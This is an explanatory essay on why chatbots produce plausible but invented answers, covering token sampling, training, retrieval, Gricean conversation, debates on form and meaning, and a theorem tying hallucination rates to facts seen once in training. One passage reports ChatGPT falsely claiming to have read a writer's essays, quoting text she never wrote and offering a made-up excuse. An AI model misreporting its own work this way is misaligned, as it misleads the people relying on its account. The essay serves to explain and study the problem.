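# Why chatbots give plausible but invented answers

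## How a chatbot composes an answer

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by choosing likely continuations. A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation, so when a person types a question, the program continues the text with a reply. The reply is nearly always fluent and often right. Sometimes it is an invented answer, a plausible statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported. Researchers usually call this "hallucination". Chatbots have invented court cases, books and company policies, and worded these answers no differently from their correct ones.

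In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a kettle maker's support chatbot how to reset the descaling light on her kettle. This kettle has no reset; the light goes out on its own once the limescale is gone. The bot replies, "Hold the power button for five seconds." Many appliances work that way, so the customer has no reason to doubt the advice. Real support bots have made similar errors. In 2025, Cursor's support bot told customers about a login policy that the code-editor company did not have.

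Nobody at the kettle company wrote that sentence, and no manual for this kettle contains it. The program put it together piece by piece.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "descaling" may split into two or three. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide to language models for researchers. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text,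 and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special token that means "end" or reaches a length limit.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that most existing language models write this way. Diffusion language models are the exception because they fill in many positions over repeated passes.

The probability of a whole reply follows from the chain rule of probability, which *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) gives for a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ:

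p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, and multiplying the factors gives the probability of the sequence. This rule is exact for any sequence, but the model has to estimate each factor. In a chat, every factor also depends on the conversation so far, including the customer's question.

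Here is the kettle reply with a probability for each token. The numbers are illustrative, and for simplicity every word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability, given all the text before it | Likely rivals at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.20 | To, Press |
| the | 0.80 | down |
| power | 0.45 | reset, descale |
| button | 0.95 | switch |
| for | 0.85 | until |
| five | 0.40 | three, ten |
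| seconds | 0.98 | full |
| . | 0.70 | and, until |

The product is about 0.016, or one chance in sixty. Any particular sentence is improbable because a reply can take so many forms. After "Hold the power button for", nearly all the probability is on lengths of time, because such sentences usually continue that way. The probability of "five" in the table reflects that pattern and the fact that five seconds is a common length for a reset, not any fact about this kettle.

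The reply "I don't have that information." would have been more helpful to the customer. Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the opening token, and then 0.10 to "don't", 0.30 to "have", 0.15 to "that", 0.60 to "information" and 0.80 to the full stop. The product is about 0.00004, some 370 times lower than for the invented instruction. Since this is only one of dozens of ways to admit ignorance, the opening token is a better guide. All the replies that begin with "I" have a combined probability of at most 0.02, and "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" also have small probabilities. "To", at 0.40, "Hold", at 0.20, and "Press", at 0.18, add up to 0.78, and each of these normally opens an instruction. The reply could still turn out not to be an instruction ("Hold on, this kettle has no reset" is good English), but that is very unlikely.

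The program could always choose the most probable token, but Barolo says this makes for dull and repetitive text. Most systems instead draw a token at random and adjust the odds with a setting called temperature. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a formula in which the program divides every score by the temperature τ before turning the scores into probabilities. This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one, so τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

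Operators who want a more consistent bot tend to lower the temperature. If the remaining 0.20 of the opening probability is spread evenly over twenty stray tokens, a temperature of τ = 0.5 raises "To" from 40% to 68% and cuts "I" from 2% to less than 0.2%. At τ = 2, "I" rises to about 4%, but more than half of all draws land on the stray tokens, and the bot starts to write nonsense. Another common setting, top-k sampling, discards all but the k most probable tokens. With k = 3, an unusually strict choice, the reply could never open with "I". Low temperature makes a bot more consistent, which is useful, but in a case like this one the bot also gives the same invented answer more often.

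### Where the probabilities come from

Pretraining supplies most of them. In this first stage the model works through a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, and repeats this over what Krishnamurthy puts at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. The result is a base model. It learns many facts this way, because "Rome" is the best guess after "The Colosseum is in the city of". But the loss does not measure truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts as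 much as a true one. The training text may include thousands of manuals that involve holding down a button, but no page about this kettle. If the kettle came out recently, the training data may predate it. Barolo notes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had training data only up to the end of September 2024.

A base model continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant using examples, ratings and rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques applied at this stage. In one common method, described by Krishnamurthy, paid annotators rank several replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards replies with a high predicted score. A penalty acts like an "elastic band",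 discouraging the chatbot from straying too far from the original model. In mathematics and programming, a program can check answers instead of annotators, for instance by running code against tests. No such program exists for a question about a kettle light, and an annotator without the manual would probably like the crisp instruction. Developers also train chatbots to be more likely to say "I don't have that information", although scoring that rewards guesses works against this.

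### What reaches the model

The operator, here the kettle maker, puts a system prompt before the customer's question. It contains standing instructions such as "You answer questions from owners of our kettles. Be brief and friendly." Barolo counts this fixed prompt among the things that separate a chatbot product from the model inside it. Post-training teaches models to follow such instructions, but the instructions affect the reply as any other text does, by changing the probabilities of what comes next. If the operator adds "Say so when you are unsure", the probability that the reply opens with "I" might rise from 0.02 to 0.15. That would be a real improvement, but most replies would still begin with an instruction to the customer. "Be brief and friendly" could easily lower the probability of "I".

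In retrieval, a separate search program uses the customer's question to search a collection, such as the company's manuals, and adds the passages it finds to the text before the model starts its reply. If one of them states that the light goes out by itself after descaling, "The light goes out by itself" becomes a likely reply. That reply is grounded because it depends on the manual and would change if the manual were different. Krishnamurthy presents retrieval as a way of tying replies to outside evidence, and it often works. However, retrieval changes only the input, and the model still draws tokens as before. If the search returns the page for the company's coffee machine, which does have a reset button, the invented instruction becomes more probable than it was with no documents.

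When a model answers, it has only its parameters, which stay fixed after training, and the text in its input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a tool that teaches beginners how language models work, states that this limit applies to every run of the model, each of which produces one token. Some chatbots appear to remember earlier conversations because the application pastes the relevant old text into the new input.

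The model can look things up only if the operator has given it a tool such as web search, and the results then become part of its input text. These tools vary a good deal between chatbots. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), an analysis of logs from programmers' chats, gives the examples of an employer's chatbot that can reach internal documents but not the internet, and one that runs on the user's own machine and can open files there. Such bots can look alike on screen, so a user may be unable to tell whether a reply followed a search.

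Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the answer depends on those steps as well as on the question. The model generates the steps the same way it generates the answer, by repeatedly drawing a token and adding it to the text. Writing out the steps can help the model catch a mistake in its working, but it doesn't supply a fact that was missing from both the parameters and the text.

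### The same steps for true and false sentences

Suppose the customer had asked how to switch the kettle on, and the bot had replied, "Press the power button." This reply is true, but the program produced it by scoring the vocabulary, drawing a token, appending it and repeating, just as it did for the false reply about the reset. It didn't check either reply against the actual kettle, and nothing in the process marks which replies are false.

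The probabilities do not mark an invented answer in any simple way either. The 0.98 on "seconds" measures how predictable the word is at that point, and a true statement in unusual wording can easily score lower than a false one in familiar wording. The model's internal state may well differ depending on whether it has the facts for a question, and that difference can shift the probabilities. But the loop has no step that checks the finished sentence against anything.

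Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another before the model produces its final scores. In a demonstration of the PatchLens tool, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is given "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome". The user then runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", copies one of these lists from layer 20 of that run, and inserts it into the same layer of the Colosseum run. The model now predicts "Paris". The later layers produce this false completion by the same operations that produced the true one. Lincroft and colleagues chose this pair of prompts because it works well, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how inventions usually arise.

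Few people picture a chatbot like this. Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 adults with no formal background in AI, most of whom used AI several times a week. Each spent a session with either PatchLens or an older teaching tool, Transformer Explainer, and then took a thirteen-question multiple-choice quiz. One question was about how a chatbot without search tools came to confidently cite a court case that does not exist. The wrong options included that it retrieved a wrong entry from a stored database of facts, and that it had a temporary glitch. The correct answer was that the model predicted likely text, the same way it produces true statements.

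The average quiz scores were 7.44 out of 13 with PatchLens and 8.66 with Transformer Explainer, where guessing would give 3.25. The difference between the tools is too uncertain to favor either. Participants took no quiz beforehand, so the scores don't measure how much anyone learned. Still, people who had just finished a lesson on the subject missed at least a third of the questions on average.

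The study does not report how many participants picked each wrong option, but a larger survey suggests how common the database picture is. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalysed their data. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database and 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% said it guesses the next words from learned patterns, and regular users did no better, at 27%. Asked separately what "hallucination" means, 18% said the system gets overwhelmed by too many questions, which is close to the idea of a glitch.

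The bot was working normally when it gave the kettle's owner a wrong answer. If she imagined that it looked answers up in a database, she would blame a wrong entry, and a reply as specific as "five seconds" would suggest to her that an entry existed. If she thought the trouble was a glitch, she would expect it to be rare and to pass. Another wrong option in the quiz, that the model had learned the false statement from its training data, is harder to dismiss because models do repeat popular myths, but it cannot explain a court case that nobody had ever written about.

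Asking the bot whether it is sure doesn't help much either. In another item in the quiz, a model writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, and the correct answer is that the "99%" is generated text like the rest of the sentence. If the customer writes back to check, the reply "Yes, this works on all our kettles" is also generated text, and it is likely to follow a confident instruction.

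## Plausible, true and logically valid answers

The kettle's owner can tell that "Hold the power button for five seconds" is the right sort of reply without knowing anything about her kettle. But that doesn't show that the instruction works, or that any reasons the bot gives support it.

A reply is plausible if it fits the linguistic conventions for its kind of text so well that a reader who doesn't know the facts would accept it. It is true if things are as it describes them. An instruction is not strictly true or false, but it implies that following it will work, so it counts as true here if it does work. A reply is logically valid if its conclusion follows from the premises in the reply or the question, meaning that the conclusion could not be false if all the premises were true.

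Validity applies only to reasoning, so each reply in the table gives a reason. Suppose that the owner has a blue kettle, and that her light is still on because she stopped descaling too early.

| Reply to "How do I reset the descaling light?" | Plausible | True | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The light goes out by itself once the limescale is gone. Yours is still on, so some limescale is left." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
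| "All our kettles reset when you hold the power button for five seconds. Yours is one of ours, so that will reset it." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "This kettle comes only in red and blue. Yours isn't red, so it is blue." | No (irrelevant) | Yes | Yes |
| "The light comes on when limescale builds up, so this kettle has no reset." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Limescale being gone, out by itself is going the light. On it stays, so is limescale left." | No (garbled) | Yes | Yes |

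A reply can meet any two of these standards and fail the third. The five-second reply is logically valid, but its premise about all the company's kettles is false. Both halves of the reply about limescale building up are true, but one doesn't establish the other, because other appliances also have a limescale light and a reset button. Valid reasoning from true premises always leads to a true conclusion, but that only helps someone who can check the premises, and the customer can't. She would probably trust the smooth false reply more than the garbled true one.

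### How convention favors a specific answer

Grammar determines little of what a reply claims, but it restricts which words can come next. Once a reply has reached "Hold the power button for", it can't end grammatically without giving a length of time. The question also influences the reply. A customer who asks how to reset a light assumes that it can be reset. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a similar case, "That goes back there", which is appropriate only if the thing was there before. A reply that opens with "To reset the light" accepts the customer's assumption. Grammar doesn't force the bot to invent an answer, since "There is no reset" is equally good English, but the bot has to depart from the question's assumption to say so.

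Genre adds a layout. A support reply typically has an apology, a cause, some steps and a closing line:

"Sorry about the trouble with your light. It can stay on after descaling if the sensor has not reset. Hold the power button for five seconds. Let us know if we can help with anything else."

The apology and the closing line can be written without any facts about the kettle, but the cause and the steps can't. The reply's format includes a cause and steps even when those facts are unavailable, so the chatbot invented a faulty sensor and a reset.

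Conversation brings further expectations, which the philosopher Paul Grice set out in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He proposed that people who talk to each other follow a cooperative principle, under which each makes the contribution that the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He sorted the details into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
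- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

A reader can judge quantity, relation and manner largely from the conversation itself. Quality concerns the speaker's beliefs and evidence, and two people can write the same sentence with very different evidence. A program fitted to conversations can therefore learn most of the visible features of cooperation, including phrases that signal quality, such as "according to the manual", without having anything that corresponds to quality itself.

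Grice also noticed that the maxims can clash. In one of his examples, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives, and his companion answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the questioner needs, but he can infer that his companion doesn't know the town and would rather be vague than guess. The same kind of inference helps explain why "five seconds" is so convincing. People who lack a detail tend to be vague, so listeners take a precise detail as a sign that the speaker knows it.

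In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation, which Stone and Stojnić examine closely, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She shared a link, and the bot called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. Later she asked whether it was actually reading her work, since it had missed a mention of Madonna and Instagram. The bot replied that it had read every word, and quoted a phrase about Instagram that she had never written. It then apologized and said it could usually read articles on Medium but had more trouble with Substack, though it had not read the Medium articles either.

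Each of these was the right kind of reply at that point. Feedback on an essay normally includes some praise, a challenge calls for evidence, and an apology calls for a reason. Convention also allows people to say they don't know. Support staff, for example, often write "Let me check with a colleague." If a bot writes this, the colleague is invented unless the operator has given the bot some way to pass the question on.

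### Formal and functional competence

Cognitive scientists have terms for part of this gap between wording and substance. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities) from functional linguistic competence (the ability to use language in real situations). Functional competence includes formal reasoning, world knowledge, tracking a situation as a text unfolds, and social reasoning.

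Two of the three standards, truth and validity, belong to the functional side, because truth relies on knowledge of the world and validity on logical reasoning. Plausibility falls on both sides, because a reply that suits a worried customer takes good grammar, which is formal, and some social reasoning, which is functional.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly mastered formal competence in English, but that their functional competence remained patchy. One test of formal competence, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. A model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. Models can also recognize the construction in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but they may have trouble inferring from it that if the syntax is better, the semantics is too.

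The distinction comes from neuroscience. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. People with semantic dementia can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual color of a pumpkin. They are a closer parallel to the kettle bot, though a loose one, because they once had the knowledge. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate brain mechanisms would not show that language and thought develop separately, and that the distinction itself needs more justification. *Large Language Models* (2023) finds the distinction useful with or without the brain evidence, which seems reasonable for sorting a chatbot's errors.

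Some of the evidence on models is out of date. Mahowald and colleagues cite GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that intensive post-training has since improved reasoning markedly, though they still see a clear gap between formal and functional competence.

They also looked for the division inside five models, using five formal and five functional tasks. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model's network that can still do the task when the researchers replace the activity everywhere else with activity from a different input. The formal circuits overlapped little with one another or with the functional circuits. If each model had a single language system, the formal circuits should have shared many components. Yet when the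 researchers tried each circuit on the other tasks, circuits of each type did better on tasks of that type. This is mixed evidence for a division, and it gives little support to the idea that a model has a fluent language unit and a separate store of facts that happens to be empty.

### From text to facts

Since pretraining doesn't reward truth, Mahowald and colleagues find it unsurprising that models make false statements. The argument behind this can be laid out in steps:

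1. Training fits the model to text.
2. Text depends on the facts only where writers wrote truly, and often enough to leave a pattern.
3. The model has no other connection to the facts.
4. So the model's output follows the facts only where the text does.

"Follows" is stronger than "matches" because an answer that follows the facts would change if the facts were different. If the Colosseum were in Naples, thousands of pages would be different, and a model trained on them would answer "Naples". No page in the training text mentions this kettle, so the text would be the same even if the kettle did have a five-second reset. The bot would have given the same answer and been right by luck.

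The conclusion follows from the premises, so any fault must lie in one of them. The premise that training fits the model to text simply describes pretraining. The claim about writers covers several ways that text can differ from the facts. Writers repeat myths. They also leave out what everybody knows, which is why common sense is underrepresented in text, as Mahowald and colleagues point out. Other statements were true when written but are now out of date, like the name of the current US president. What counts as "often enough" depends on the kind of fact, and a statistical theorem gives an exact answer for some kinds.

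The training text can contain the pattern behind a sentence even if nobody wrote that sentence. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which most of the sequences of five or more words it generated were new. A model that has learned how addition works can correctly answer a sum that appears nowhere in its training text. But going beyond the text in this way also produces the five-second reset, which extends a real pattern among appliances to a kettle that doesn't fit it.

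The weak premise is that the model has no other connection to the facts. This is fair for a base model, which has only its training text to draw on. Post-training and, in many chatbots, retrieval add other connections, so the argument applies to a chatbot only on questions that neither of these covers. The question about the kettle light is one of them if the search doesn't find the manual.

### The dispute over form and meaning

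Some linguists make a more radical claim, that a model trained on text alone cannot even learn what the words mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M is the set of pairs (e, i) where someone can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Training only on text gives a model expressions without intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions. They conclude the same about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across uses.

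"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. A makes sense of this reply because she assumes, as Grice would expect, that whoever wrote it was cooperating. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help her because it has never learned what object the word "stick" refers to.

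The story has not held up well as a forecast. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots handle practical questions far better. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument, because they limited it to systems trained purely to predict text. They allowed that other training data might teach some meaning. For instance, they accepted that tests attached to computer code give a learner partial access to what the code does, if the learner's developer has equipped it to interpret them. Post-training supplies information of this kind.

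Bender and Koller warn in passing against confusing communicative intent with truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. That warning matters more for invented answers. A new employee on the kettle company's support desk would know what "reset" means, but on her first day, without the manual, she would have no more information about the light than the bot has. Similarly, a model could learn the meaning of every word in the customer's question and still lack the answer.

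*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "stochastic parrot" for a program that strings words together by statistical rules. Readers find meaning in its text because they interpret any text in a language they know as meaningful, but the paper calls this comprehension an illusion if the program meant nothing by it. Rehak (2025) goes further in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, arguing that language models are not knowledge models, that truth is not a relevant criterion for their responses, and that strictly speaking they cannot make mistakes.

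This confuses a claim about how a chatbot produces a sentence with a claim about the sentence itself. Nothing checks a sentence against the world as the chatbot draws tokens, but the sentence can still be false. A customer who holds down the button and sees the light stay on has found that it is.

Stone and Stojnić defend her judgment. They start from three propositions that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. They reject the second, citing evidence from human speech. If a trivia contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, the contestant has said something false and loses the point. The sentence keeps its ordinary meaning even though the speaker didn't intend it.

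A defender of the parrot view could answer that this speaker does at least intend to communicate something. Stone and Stojnić avoid this difficulty with another comparison. A chess program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess, yet its outputs count as moves in the game. Similarly, the words in the bot's reply have their ordinary English meaning because the program acquired them from people who used them and selects them according to the conventions of English. This account of how words pass from speakers to models is open to dispute, but it fits ordinary practice much better than the alternative, under which nobody could call the five-second instruction wrong. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave aside whether the bot itself asserts anything.

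### What text does carry

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, rejects the demand for meaning beyond the text. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that is said and written and regarded frequency of use as its main organizing principle. On this view, a word like "justice" gets its meaning mostly from its relations to "law", "fairness" and thousands of other words, and a model that has mastered those relations has mastered the language. Borchmann concludes that models are imperfect tools because they "only" model language.

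This describes the kettle reply well. The reply has no faults as English support writing, and better modeling of language alone would not fix it. Borchmann's standard for judging models is less help to the customer. He compares the demand for grounded meaning to asking whether a calculator understands "1 + 2". People need a calculator only to get sums right, and its designers built it to follow the rules of arithmetic. No comparable rule lets a model work out how a particular kettle behaves from the relations among English words.

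However, the text that people write is connected to the world. People wrote about the Colosseum because they had visited it, measured it or read someone who had. Mahowald and colleagues note that patterns of words on the web contain facts, such as who first walked on the moon, and common sense, such as what a lemon tastes like. They expect that a model could in principle acquire much functional competence from language alone. Borchmann cites a related argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models can use words to refer to real things because the training texts already link those words to the world.

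This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a language model cannot contain facts. It also explains why so many chatbot answers are true, which would be unlikely if models learned only style from the text. But it applies only if someone recorded the fact, or enough related facts for the model to work it out.

People can therefore fairly call a chatbot's answers "linguistic rather than factual" in the sense that pretraining rewards a match with text and the program produces answers without comparing them with the world. But the model does contain facts, and its sentences can be true or false. The phrase also fits some answers better than others. When someone asks where the Colosseum is, the conventions of English call for the name of a city, and the facts that writers recorded lead the model to "Rome". The customer's question about her kettle calls for an instruction, but the model has no record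 of this kettle to help determine which instruction to give.

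## Facts that language patterns cannot supply

Someone who had read everything ever written about birthdays still couldn't work out the birthday of a stranger not mentioned in any of it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a base model that fits its training text well will state false birthdays, even if every sentence in that text is true. The proof is about pretraining, but they also argue that such errors persist after post-training because grading rewards guesses. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

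In May 2025 Adam Kalai, the first author, and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong. These were finished chatbots, so their answers illustrate the problem but do not test a theorem about base models.

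### Spelling, counting and birthdays

Kalai and colleagues compare birthdays with two other things a model can get wrong, one of which is spelling. Models seldom misspell common words, such as by writing "Greatings" for "Greetings", because the training text contains so many examples of those words.

Counting letters also follows a rule, but a model may be badly suited to learning it. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did no better, with some answers as high as 7. One obstacle is that the model receives the word as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the data can't explain the difference.

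A trigram model, an older type of program, is a clear example of a poor model. It predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It will be wrong at least half the time on this pair, however much text it was trained on. A model that uses more of the preceding words doesn't have this problem.

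Such improvements don't help with birthdays, because there is no rule to learn. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the forerunner of the 2025 paper, call such facts arbitrary. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, follow a rule that a model can apply even if it has never seen the two numbers together. They find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong. Models still do so for other reasons, sometimes because familiar wording overrides what they have learned.

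### From sorting statements to writing them

The proof links writing to sorting statements into correct and incorrect ones, which looks like an easier task. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem, and they use "valid" to mean free of error, not logically valid.

Any language model can double as a sorter. Look up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and label the statement correct if the probability is above a threshold and incorrect if it isn't. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible wrong statements. Now test the sorter on a mixture: half the statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are true, and the other half are random errors. The share that the sorter mislabels is its misclassification rate. The theorem turns this into a minimum for the share of errors in what the model writes:

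error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of correct answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − calibration gap

The calibration gap, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total probability that those statements have in the source of the training text.

Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The sorter therefore labels every date incorrect. It misclassifies all the true statements in the test and none of the false ones, for an error rate of 50%. Two responses count as correct, the true date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives the model a minimum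 error rate of 99.5%, very close to its real error rate of 364/365, or 99.7%.

The factor of two arises because false statements make up half of the test. Each false statement is 1/364 of that half, and so 1/728 of the whole test. The model writes a false statement above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/364, which is more than double the statement's share of the test. The reasoning for true statements below the threshold is less direct. If δ is zero, the model must give everything below the threshold as much probability in total as the source does. Few true statements fall below the threshold and each gets very little probability, so nearly all of that total has to go to false ones.

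### Why base models tend to be calibrated

In the everyday sense, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires less, because it compares totals at a single threshold. Even a useless model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a gap of zero.

Pretraining pushes the gap, δ, towards zero. One way to adjust a model is to multiply the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. Kalai and colleagues show that at s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the loss changes with s at a rate whose size is exactly δ. So if there is a gap, a small change in s would reduce the loss, and a model at a minimum of the loss has no gap. This holds for any model flexible enough to make this adjustment, as a large model presumably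 is.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions also give the theory some support. They found that the base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, and that the match got worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. This evidence is indirect because, as Kalai and Vempala themselves point out, choosing between A, B, C and D is different from writing freely.

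### Facts that appear once

Applying the bound to real training text requires estimating how many birthdays the text leaves out. The estimation method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a training text contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one for each of two people whose obituaries appeared in a local paper. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which here is 2 in 10, or 20%. The theorem uses this rate, not the share of people who appear once, which is 2 in 4.

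If we remove one of the ten statements at random, the chance that it is about someone the other nine don't mention is also 2 in 10, because only the two singletons meet that condition. The singleton rate therefore estimates how likely the next statement from the same source is to be about someone new. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate, but the same reasoning applies to ten million.

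The singletons, the facts the model saw only once, serve only to estimate how many other people are missing from the text. A model could memorize both obituaries perfectly and the bound would be the same, so the theorem does not imply that the model gets those facts wrong.

Training could not have depended on these missing people's dates, because the dates were not in the text. The proof can therefore treat them as if they were drawn at random after training. However the sorter labels the possible dates, it will be wrong about half the time on average. Doubling one half gives one, so the full missing mass counts towards the minimum error rate. The singleton rate estimates the missing mass.

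### The 20% rule in numbers

Kalai and colleagues offer a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, expect a base model to get at least 20% of them wrong. The theorem behind it has some deductions. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration (δ = 0) and a million examples, the sum is

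0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.1179 − 0 = 0.077

so the guaranteed error rate is only about 7.7%. With 100 million examples, the third term shrinks to 0.0146 and the guarantee rises to about 18%.

The third term allows for chance in sampling, since a particular text may contain more singletons than the missing mass would lead us to expect. This allowance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The second term doesn't depend on N, so the guarantee can approach 19.5% but never reach 20%.

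The error rate can be high even when the guaranteed minimum is low. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated learner that memorizes every date it has seen and picks a date at random for everyone else, and they calculate an upper limit on its errors. The table gives the guaranteed minimum and this upper limit for a singleton rate of 20%.

| Birthday statements in training (N) | Allowance for luck | Guaranteed minimum error | Upper limit for the simple learner |
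|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | None | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The rule of thumb is thus a reasonable estimate at any of the larger sizes, but close to a guarantee only when N is very large. N counts birthday statements, not tokens, so a text of ten trillion tokens could still have a modest N.

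The 20% is a share of questions, not people, assuming users ask about each person in proportion to how often the training text discusses them. Einstein's birthday therefore counts many times. If users asked about everyone equally often, a model would probably do much worse.

### Company policies as arbitrary facts

A company policy is a lot like a stranger's birthday, in that customers can't deduce it and hardly anyone but the company has a reason to write it down. A shop that accepts returns for 45 days, for example, could just as easily have chosen 40.

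An academic article's title appears in the journal, in indexes, on the author's web page and in other articles, so few titles should occur only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically inevitable, and that the many that models produce must have some other cause, perhaps a lack of room in the model's parameters. By contrast, a small shop's returns policy may be on only one page of one website. If other sites copy the page, developers may well remove those copies when they routinely filter duplicates from the training data.

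The theorem's definition of an arbitrary fact fits policies only loosely, though. It requires all possible answers to be equally likely, whereas return periods cluster around a few familiar numbers such as 30 days. A model that answers "30 days" for every shop will often be right, but it will mislead customers of shops with unusual rules.

The definition also works best when there are many wrong answers. If only five return periods were plausible, four would be wrong, and the second term would be 2/4, or 50 percentage points, which cancels the guarantee. The bound is weak in this case, but a model guessing blindly among five equally likely periods would still be wrong 80% of the time. Most policies also have several parts. Five periods, four ways of charging for postage, six rules about the condition of the goods and three about sale items make 360 possible policies, nearly as many as there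 are possible birthdays.

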